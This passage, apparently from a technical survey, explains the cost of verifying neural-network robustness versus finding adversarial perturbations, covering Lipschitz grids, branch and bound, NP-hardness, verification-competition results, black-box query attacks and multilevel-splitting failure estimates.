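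Enumeration works when the attacker controls very few values. With five values, there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible versions, which a graphics processor could check quickly. With ten values, there are about 2 trillion.

### Turning a grid into a proof

If the model accepts any real number, the perturbation set is infinite, and checking some points proves nothing about the gaps between them. It does if the output can't change much across a gap. Let g(x) be the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so the model is right when g is positive. A Lipschitz constant K limits how fast the margin can change:

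|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the best Lipschitz constant for a region as the supremum, over all pairs of points in the region, of the change in output divided by the distance between the points. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) notes that every network with bounded inputs has a finite Lipschitz constant.

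If the margin at a point z is more than Kr, it is positive everywhere within a distance r of z. If every tested point meets this condition, and the balls of radius r around those points cover the whole perturbation set, the defender has ruled out every harmful perturbation.

The covering number N is the smallest number of balls that will do. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε it is

N = ⌈ε/r⌉^d

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a ball in any norm, N lies between (ε/r)^d and (1 + 2ε/r)^d. The lower limit comes from volume, since a ball of radius ε has (ε/r)^d times the volume of a ball of radius r.

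One test is enough if the margin at the original image exceeds Kε. If the margin is slightly smaller and r has to be ε/2, the ℓ∞ grid needs 2^d points, which is 32 for a network with five inputs and about 10⁹²⁵ for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification, finds grids most helpful for networks with fewer inputs. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) replaces the even grid with an adaptive search that uses the Lipschitz property to find the lowest and highest outputs, but this can still need exponentially many points in the worst case.

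The defender also needs a value for K. Szegedy and colleagues found the largest factor by which each layer's weights can lengthen a vector, then multiplied these factors together. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that this product is usually too large to be useful. A tiny network from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows why. It has one input and two neurons, and its output always equals its input, so the true K is 1. The weights in each of its two layers can lengthen a vector by a factor of up to √2, so the product is 2. Ten copies of the network in a row still return the input unchanged, but the product is now 1,024. Overestimating K by that much makes the grid about 1,024 times finer along every dimension.

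### Branch and bound

Exact verification avoids the grid by using the structure of the network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when z is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once we know which neurons are active, the network is a linear function. A ReLU network is therefore made up of linear pieces, each covering infinitely many inputs, and linear programming can efficiently find the lowest margin on each piece.

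Ruling out every harmful perturbation is hard because n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. Katz and colleagues report that solvers that go through these combinations do face this exponential growth in practice, so they can handle only very small networks. Branch and bound tries to eliminate many combinations at once.

1. Work out the lowest and highest value, l and u, that each neuron's z can take over the perturbation set. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active, and if u is at most 0, it never is. Only neurons with l < 0 < u are undecided.
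2. Replace each undecided neuron with a linear relaxation, a pair of straight lines that enclose the ReLU, and compute a lower bound on the margin.
3. If the bound is positive, discard this part of the problem as safe. Otherwise, look for a real counterexample, and stop if there is one.
4. If there is neither a proof nor a counterexample, split the problem in two and repeat the steps on each part. The split can cut an input's range in half, or it can assume that one undecided neuron is active in one part and inactive in the other.

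Weng and colleagues use the relaxation

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

A network with two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the perturbation consists of two numbers, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a − b), and the margin is 2.6 − h₁ − h₂. Both a + b and a − b range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are undecided.

The crudest bound treats the neurons separately. Each outputs at most 2, so the margin is at least 2.6 − 4 = −1.4, which is too low to rule out a harmful perturbation. The relaxation gives a tighter bound because it accounts for how both neurons depend on a and b, with h₁ ≤ (a + b + 2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (a − b + 2)/2. Adding these cancels b and leaves a + 2, which is at most 3, so the margin is at least −0.4. This bound is still negative and no counterexample exists, so the verifier has to split.

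| Part of the problem | h₁ + h₂ is at most | Margin is at least | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | −0.4 | Split on the first neuron |
| First neuron inactive | 2 | 0.6 | Safe |
| First neuron active | 3 | −0.4 | Split on the second neuron |
| First active, second inactive | 2 | 0.6 | Safe |
| Both active | 2 | 0.6 | Safe |

The proof needs three final parts instead of four, because the relaxation settled the whole case where the first neuron is inactive. The true lowest margin is 0.6, at a = 1. If the constant in the margin were 1.9 instead of 2.6, the margin there would be −0.1, and that perturbation would be a counterexample.

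Splitting the inputs also works here. The half where a < 0 is proved safe without further splitting. The other half has a bound of −0.07, slightly too low to prove it safe, but splitting it at b = 0 gives two quarters with a bound of 0.1 each.

Stopping after the relaxation, without splitting, takes much less computation but may not determine whether a harmful perturbation exists. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' relaxation method certified distances within a factor of two or three of the exact minimum found by Reluplex, and was more than 10,000 times faster.

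### Which exponent applies

Cutting each of d input ranges in half once creates 2^d parts. Settling all k undecided neurons creates at most 2^k parts, a limit in which d doesn't appear. Verifiers choose between these two kinds of splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a verifier that splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

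Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Splitting the inputs makes sense here, because cutting each input range into ten gives 100,000 boxes, while the 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations. For a CIFAR-10 network with 20 undecided neurons, splitting those neurons gives at most about a million parts, while halving each input range gives about 10⁹²⁵.

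The number of undecided neurons depends on the weights, the tightness of the bounds and the budget ε, since a larger ε lets more neurons change sign. Verification doesn't take a lot of computation just because the input has many dimensions. A linear classifier has no undecided neurons, and one short calculation gives the most an attacker can lower its margin, whether it has 3,072 inputs or 150,528.

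When a network has few inputs, most combinations of active and inactive neurons can't occur. If all 300 neurons were in one layer, each would divide the five-dimensional input space with a single flat cut, and 300 cuts make at most about 20 billion regions. For fixed d, the maximum number of regions that n cuts make in d dimensions grows like n^d, so d is again the exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that simple enumeration is close to the best possible in how its running time depends on d, even for networks with a single hidden layer and few, small weights.

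### What the hardness results prove

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Verification here means deciding whether some input that satisfies one set of linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another. For an ℓ∞ attack, the input constraints describe the ball, and the output constraints require a wrong label to score at least as high as the correct one.

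NP-completeness means that a "yes" answer is easy to check, by running the network on the harmful perturbation, and that the question is at least as hard as every other problem whose "yes" answers are easy to check. An algorithm that always answered it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the network's description) would prove that P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

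Proving that the problem is in NP takes some care, because a harmful perturbation might need numbers with too many digits to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) bounds the length of these numbers, a step missing from an earlier proof. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and simple limits.

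A single harmful perturbation is a short proof that a network is not robust, but unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt, some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness.

Even approximating the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation can be hard. Suppose that length is r₀ and an algorithm certifies a shorter distance r. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that r₀/r is at most (1 − o(1)) ln n for every ReLU network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2. The proof covers only the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, not the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms that image benchmarks use. Under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm that runs in 2^(o(n^c)) time can give the same guarantee, for some constant c between 0 and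 1.

All these theorems describe how verification time grows with size for the hardest networks. They don't predict how long it takes to verify a particular trained network. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex could ignore many of the neurons in ACAS Xu, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more. Training can also make a network easier to verify.

Even networks designed to be hard to verify can be manageable when they are small. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition encodes 3-SAT logic puzzles, a standard starting point for NP-hardness proofs, as networks with up to 100 inputs. Four tools solved all 100 instances.

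We can't assume that typical networks are easy to verify either. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that exact verification can remain hard after a little randomness is added to the weights, so the difficulty does not depend on finely tuned weights. How hard ordinary trained networks are to verify largely has to be determined by experiment.

### What verifiers can do

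The main experiment is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. The organisers run every verification tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The time limits for a set of related instances normally total at most six hours. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew, and the competition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in an extended track. The 2026 competition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

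The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both years. It runs branch and bound on a graphics processor and uses gradients to tighten the relaxations. The table gives its results in the regular track.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Proved | 1,493 (55%) | 1,982 (59%) |
| Refuted | 1,082 (40%) | 1,182 (35%) |
| No correct answer | 124 (5%) | 209 (6%) |

These shares make verification look easier than it is for images. In both years, 1,080 of the instances came from one benchmark, safeNLP, and the winner solved all of them. Its networks have only 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Without safeNLP, 9% of the 2026 instances got no correct answer. The next table shows how much the winner's results varied between benchmarks that year.

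| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
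| VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the number of inputs nor the number of parameters predicts the result. VGG-16, an ImageNet network, has by far the most of both, yet the winner proved all 18 properties. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer neurons undecided than changing the whole image would. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. Their benchmark also excludes images that a basic verifier or a strong attack could settle, so a larger share is unresolved than would be for randomly chosen images.

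ACAS Xu shows how much the algorithms have improved. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances in the regular track, only 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

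Refuting a property takes a much simpler method than proving one. An entry called SuperSimple runs PGD and then a relaxation, with no splitting. In 2026 it refuted 1,007 instances, 85% as many as the winner, but proved only 544, or 27% as many. On CIFAR-100 it found all 33 counterexamples that the winner found but proved nothing, partly because the benchmark leaves out images that a basic relaxation can certify.

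### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but in 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and not on another. Different hardware can round the results of arithmetic differently, which can change the network's chosen label when two labels have almost equal scores.

The organisers therefore scored that year's competition twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of one in a million. The difference was large on a benchmark of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. With no tolerance, α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples on all 50 instances, and another tool, CORA, received credit for proofs that contradicted 18 of them. With the tolerance, all 18 proofs counted as errors.

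For 2026, Ladner and colleagues specified the software used to check counterexamples and required the input to meet its limits exactly. A counterexample whose output meets its limits only to within 0.0001 still earns the tool its points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. They concede that these rules make scoring repeatable but don't settle borderline cases, because the reference software also rounds. Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the network as it runs.

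Claimed proofs are harder to check than counterexamples, because tools don't have to submit a proof that other software can verify. A claim is accepted unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2026 the tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs on all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted them, but the benchmark had already removed images on which a strong attack succeeded, so an incorrect claim could easily go unnoticed. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

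### Whole test sets and deployed models

Each instance covers the perturbations of one input, so certifying a model's accuracy takes thousands of proofs. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six networks to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Its last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to show the range in which the true adversarial robustness lies.

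| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but may be the more robust of the two. The ranges of possible robust accuracy for the two networks overlap because the verifier timed out on some inputs. Across all six networks, the 2,994 timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

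At the standard budget of 8/255, timeouts are rare and the main drawback is lower accuracy. The best model in Bunzel's comparison is far more accurate, scoring 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. A better attack could lower that 75.28%, but no attack within this budget can push the standard-width network below its certified 35.49%.

Deployed models are often far larger than any in the competition. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,270 times as many as VGG-16. Language models like GPT-3 are transformers, and the competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Even on these small networks, with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the winning tool returned no answer for 77 of 200 images. Certificates based on random sampling can cover larger networks, but they have a small probability of being wrong.

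## What it costs to find one harmful perturbation

An attacker's task is much easier than a verifier's because the attacker needs only one perturbation that makes the model fail. The attacker can therefore ignore almost all of the 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible versions of a CIFAR-10 image and use any information that helps find a failure. The amount of work depends mainly on whether the attacker can compute the model's gradient or sees only its outputs.

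### The cost of a gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to an image has d entries, and backpropagation computes them all without taking d times as much work as computing the loss. The computer runs the network once (a forward pass) and stores every intermediate result. It then goes through the same operations in reverse (a backward pass), calculating how strongly the loss depends on each result.

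The product of three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, is a small example of the method. The forward pass computes 2 × 3 = 6 and then 6 × 4 = 24. The backward pass starts from the last multiplication, where the output changes 6 times as fast as the third input and 4 times as fast as the intermediate result. It reuses the 4 to compute the derivatives for the first two inputs, 4 × 3 = 12 and 4 × 2 = 8. For a product of 3,072 inputs, the backward pass needs at most 6,142 multiplications, while computing each derivative separately would take about 9.4 million.

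The saving applies to any function built from elementary operations. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov et al., 2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, gives a theorem that he and two co-authors proved in the 1980s. If a program computes a function in T elementary operations, a computer can get the function's value and whole gradient in at most C × T operations, where C doesn't depend on d. However, this takes more memory, because the computer has to store intermediate results for the backward pass.

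The research group Epoch AI estimates that a backward pass through a deep network takes one to three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, typically twice as much. Computing a gradient requires both passes, so it typically takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. For functions in general, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the arithmetic for a gradient at 4 or 5 times that of evaluating the function. Epoch AI's estimate is for training, which also requires the gradient with respect to the weights, so an attacker who needs only the input gradient may use less arithmetic.

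### When one step is enough

For a linear classifier with two labels, a single gradient solves the attacker's problem completely. Suppose the score w·x + b is positive when the classifier is right. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can lower the score by at most

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

by moving every input value by ε against the sign of its weight. The perturbation set is a cube with 2³⁰⁷² corners, or about 10⁹²⁵, and the signs identify the most harmful corner without comparing any of them. This works because each value's effect on the score is independent of the others, so the attacker faces 3,072 separate two-way choices. With ten labels, the attacker repeats the calculation for each of the nine wrong ones.

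If this step fails against a linear classifier, no perturbation in the set can succeed. Against a deep network, another perturbation could still succeed, because the gradient at one point may be a poor guide to the loss further away.

PGD with small steps can get stuck on the two-neuron network from the previous section. In the version with margin 1.9 − ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b), where a and b are between −1 and 1, about 2.6% of perturbations make the margin negative. PGD finds one from three quarters of random starting points. In the remaining quarter, where a is negative and larger in absolute value than b, both neurons output zero and the gradient is zero, so PGD never moves. Restarting from a new random point solves this problem, since five starts would all land in that quarter only about once in 1,000 attempts.

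Nobody knows in advance what share of starting points lead to the harmful region in a real network. If the share is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 random starts still misses the region 37% of the time. If it is zero, restarts don't help.

The cost of PGD on one image is therefore about

steps × restarts × 3 forward passes

A 20-step attack with ten restarts takes as much computation as 600 forward passes per image, or 6 million for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A graphics processor that classifies 10,000 such images a second would finish in ten minutes.

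More attack steps can bring fairly small gains. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) reports attacks on 100 images that a leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had classified correctly, using the standard budget of 8/255. The one-step fast gradient sign method succeeded on 13 images, and PGD with up to 10,000 steps succeeded on 18. With so few images, the true success rate for PGD could be anywhere from about 11% to 27%.

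### Estimating the gradient from outputs

An attacker who can only send inputs and read probabilities can estimate each derivative by changing one value slightly:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x))/h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ is the perturbation that adds 1 to value i and leaves the others unchanged. The method needs one query for the original image and one for each input value, or d + 1 in total. A single gradient takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Twenty steps of PGD on the larger image would take about 3 million queries. h is also hard to choose, because rounding errors dominate when it is too small and the curvature of the loss distorts the estimate when it is too large.

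Random directions let the attacker use fewer queries. The attacker draws a vector u of d independent Gaussian numbers, measures how fast the loss changes along u, and multiplies u by that rate. The average of N such vectors is an estimate of the gradient. It is right on average, apart from a small effect of the step length, but it is very noisy. Its typical error, relative to the length of the true gradient, is

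√((d + 1)/N)

With 100 directions on the larger image, the error is about 39 times as long as the gradient. Reducing it to 10% of the gradient's length would take about 15 million directions, far more than the 150,529 queries needed to change one value at a time. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) found that matching the accuracy of one-at-a-time changes takes at least on the order of d random directions, and concluded that random directions have no advantage in standard optimisation methods.

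Attackers can often manage with a much worse estimate, as long as it points roughly the right way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculated it for attackers who see only the model's chosen label. Such an attacker can find the distance to the decision boundary in one direction, then use a single query to test whether a slightly different direction reaches the boundary sooner. After q tests along random directions at right angles to each other, the expected cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about

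√(2q/(πd))

For q = 200, the similarity is 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on the larger image. An attacker who also learned how much each direction helps would get about √(q/d), or 0.26 and 0.04. Seeing only labels therefore reduces the similarity by just a fifth, although finding the boundary takes extra queries.

If the boundary is flat, an attack that moves in a direction with a similarity of 0.20 must travel five times the minimum distance to reach it. An undefended network often has harmful perturbations far smaller than the budget, so even a direction this poor can work. This helps explain why real attacks can succeed with far fewer than d + 1 queries.

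For smooth convex functions, however, Gasnikov and colleagues report a worst-case lower bound that grows with the dimension d. Unless the required accuracy is very high, any method that uses only function values needs on the order of d times as many evaluations as the best gradient method needs gradients. The bound doesn't apply directly to attacks, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex and an attacker only has to cross a boundary, not find the exact worst point.

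### Using what is known about images and models

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can change a patch of pixels together and search over far fewer numbers. Square Attack (2020) adds coloured squares of various sizes and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. Other attacks search only smooth, low-frequency patterns.

Krone and colleagues' attack, RIBA, creates its ImageNet perturbations at 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges them. For a 224 by 224 image, this cuts the search from 150,528 numbers to 3,072, a factor of 49. By the formula above, the same number of queries then gives a similarity seven times as high, though only to the part of the gradient that the smaller search can represent.

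In *Spanning attack*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) shrank the search space by collecting fewer than 1,000 unlabelled real images and allowing only perturbations that were weighted sums of them. This typically cut the number of queries by more than half.

A substitute model can provide a first guess at the gradient, and even a poor substitute can be useful. According to Ma and colleagues' formulas, adding a substitute to a 3,072-dimensional attack helps once its gradient has a cosine similarity of about 0.014 with the true one, which is the average absolute similarity for a random direction.

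They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation found after different numbers of queries. The rows without a substitute are for Sign-OPT, a method from 2020.

| Target model | Substitutes | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | None | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 1 | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
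| ResNet-101 | 5 | 15.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Swin Transformer | None | 86.4 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 9.9 |
| Swin Transformer | 1 | 69.4 | 39.4 | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 41.2 | 18.0 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Swin Transformer | 5 | 37.7 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful if the perturbation's length is at most 12.3, which is about 8 colour levels per value if spread evenly. Against the Swin Transformer, the average length falls to 12.3 after about 8,000 queries without a substitute model and about 2,000 with five.

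The choice of substitute matters a lot. Using ResNet-50 as the substitute more than halves the perturbation length against the closely related ResNet-101 at every query count in the table. ResNet-50 hardly helps against the Swin Transformer, which has a different design, until the attacker adds a second substitute closer to a transformer.

### How many queries attacks take

In 2020, Wang and colleagues wrote that attacks using only predicted labels typically needed more than 10,000 queries per image. Attacks that also use probabilities need far fewer. One of these, RIBA, trains a small network on the results of past queries to predict which new perturbations will do the most harm. Krone and colleagues compared it with Square Attack and with SimBA, a 2019 method that adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time. The table gives the median number of queries for successful attacks, with the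 success rate in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA (2019) | 116 (99.8%) | 1,021 (84.8%) | 690 (80.4%) |
| Square Attack (2020) | 67 (100%) | 31 (99.6%) | 102 (99.9%) |
| RIBA (2026) | 50 (100%) | 66 (99.2%) | 79 (100%) |

The ImageNet images have at least 49 times as many values as the CIFAR-10 images, yet the two better attacks need about the same number of queries on both. This is partly because Krone and colleagues allowed larger perturbations on ImageNet. Their limit was 0.05 on ImageNet, more than three times the now-standard 4/255, and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10.

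RIBA's lead on CIFAR-10 is also less impressive than it looks, because its settings were tuned on that network while the other attacks used their suggested settings. Its advantage on difficult images is more convincing. On the hardest 5% of images for each attack against Inception-v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,779.

Adversarial training makes the search harder. On the 100 images tested on the robust network above, RIBA succeeded on 18, the same number as PGD. Its successful attacks took a median of 414 queries.

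Attackers can reduce the number of queries much further by doing more work in advance. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) trains a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages, before attacking the target. Its targeted attacks on the ImageNet network DenseNet-169 succeeded 93.71% of the time with an average of 2.12 queries. Against DeiT-Base, a transformer, the success rate was 64.05% with about 60 queries. Query counts don't include the training, so on their own they are a poor measure of an attacker's total effort.

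They still matter when a service charges for queries or limits them. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) puts practical limits at a few hundred to a few thousand queries. Most of the attacks in the last table fit within that range, but many label-only attacks without a substitute model don't.

### Lower bounds on the number of queries

Measured query counts don't rule out an attack that needs fewer queries. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) prove lower limits on the number of queries that apply to every attack in their setting. Their attacker sees only the model's labels but has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, though not the training set.

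After making the queries, the attacker must commit to a rule that assigns a perturbation to every possible input. The attack succeeds if this rule causes a large enough share, normally half, of the failures that an attacker with full access could cause.

The proof is based on counting the cases an attacker can distinguish, which is at most 2^q with q yes-or-no answers. If no single rule works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might produce, the attacker needs about log₂(1/s) queries, or about 20 when s is one in a million.

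One result concerns the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. The data lie on two parallel line segments in a plane, one for each class, and the classifier makes mistakes where one segment has a gap between training points. The gaps are in random places, so finding one does little to help an attacker find the others. If the classifier is trained on m points, the attacker needs on the order of m queries to cause a share of the possible failures that depends on the distance between the segments. The attacker would need only a few queries against a linear classifier on the same data, enough to locate two points on its boundary.

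The other main result is a lower bound of order d on the number of queries for quadratic networks on the two concentric spheres described earlier, where the network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The proof replaces the network's actual errors with one randomly placed cap that covers 1% of a sphere, so it doesn't cover the actual errors. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that those errors, which are more complicated, are at least as hard to find. They expect about d² queries to be enough, since describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers.

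Głuch and Urbanke also prove that higher accuracy can raise the number of queries an attacker needs. They cite a quadratic network in 500 dimensions with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, which an attacker with full access could still fool on half of all inputs. If no input near the data is more error-prone than average, their formula gives a lower bound of 64 queries, but few services would block a user after that many.

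These limits don't conflict with a median of 50 queries per image, because Krone and colleagues attacked images one at a time, while Głuch and Urbanke's attacker needs a rule that works across the whole distribution. Neither of the two main bounds covers deep networks trained on photographs.

### Why text is harder to search

The number of combinations is not the main obstacle to finding a harmful perturbation. The earlier example of adding 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allowed 10¹⁰⁰ strings. A CIFAR-10 attack chooses among 10⁹²⁵ corners but is usually the easier search.

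The main obstacle is that tokens are discrete. A gradient describes only very small changes, so its estimate of the effect of replacing a token may be badly wrong. Measuring the actual effect requires a forward pass. With 20 positions and 100,000 choices for each, testing every single-token replacement would take about 2 million forward passes, while one step of PGD takes about as much compute as three.

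Tokens also change each other's meaning, so choosing the best token for each position separately may not produce the best string. An attacker therefore can't rely on the separate choices that made the linear classifier easy to attack. Language models are still vulnerable, because people can reword a request without using gradients.

### One success against every possibility

The attacker can stop at the first harmful perturbation, whereas the defender has to exclude every one in the set.

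Attackers may also be able to choose the input. If an attack works on 18% of images and the attacker can pick from 20 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is about 98%.

The defender has one advantage, full access to the model, but doesn't use it when testing only through queries. Wang and colleagues warned in their 2020 paper that the large number of queries needed can create "a false sense of model robustness", because a search that runs out of queries before finding a harmful perturbation gives the same result as one where none exists.

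Even a long gradient search that finds no harmful perturbation doesn't prove that none exists. In Krone and colleagues' test, PGD ran for up to 10,000 steps and found no harmful perturbation for 82 of the 100 images. The network's adversarial robustness on those 100 images could be anywhere from 0% to 82%, and only certificates could raise the lower bound.

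## Estimating how often a model fails under a stated distribution

Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often a model fails when perturbations follow a known distribution μ, but it can't prove that no harmful perturbation exists. The number of samples needed for this bound doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions.

### How many samples it takes

Suppose a model fails with probability p, and an evaluator draws n independent perturbations from μ. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures appear, the evaluator can reject, at 95% confidence, every p that would make this chance less than 5%. That leaves

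p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so showing that a model fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure. A single failure among the 3 million would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

The input dimension d doesn't appear in the formula because each draw has only two outcomes, failure or success. The same 3 million draws are enough for a model with five inputs or one with 150,528, although each forward pass takes longer on a larger image.

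A graphics processor that classifies 10,000 CIFAR-10 images a second would finish 3 million draws around one image in five minutes. Repeating this for all 10,000 test images would take 35 days. An evaluator who only wants the average failure rate can pick a new test image for each draw, so 3 million draws in total are enough. But an average failure rate of one in a million could mean that one image in 10,000 fails 1% of the time.

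Measuring a small failure rate takes more draws than putting an upper bound on it. With n draws and a failure rate of p, the typical relative error is about 1/√(np), so measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million draws.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a chain of more common ones. Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951 in work on particle transmission. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted a later version to neural networks. Let s be the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label, so that the model fails when s reaches zero.

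1. Draw N perturbations from μ and compute s for each.
2. Set a level at the value of s that the top 10% reach, or at zero if that is lower.
3. Discard every perturbation below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level. A further acceptance rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the perturbations above the level as likely, relative to each other, as they are under μ.
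5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived at each level.

If the first six levels each keep 10% of the perturbations and the last keeps 30%, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. With 10,000 perturbations and 1,000 steps for each copy, splitting takes about 60 million forward passes. The relative error would be about 7.5% if the perturbations at each level were independent, and plain sampling would need about 590 million draws to match that error. The advantage grows as failures become rarer, because making the failure ten times rarer adds 10 million passes to splitting but multiplies the number of plain draws by ten.

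Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed the eight rarest even with 10 billion draws. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Both methods correctly estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328 properties.

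Splitting can return zero only if it has a stopping rule, because otherwise it would keep raising the level indefinitely. Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment.

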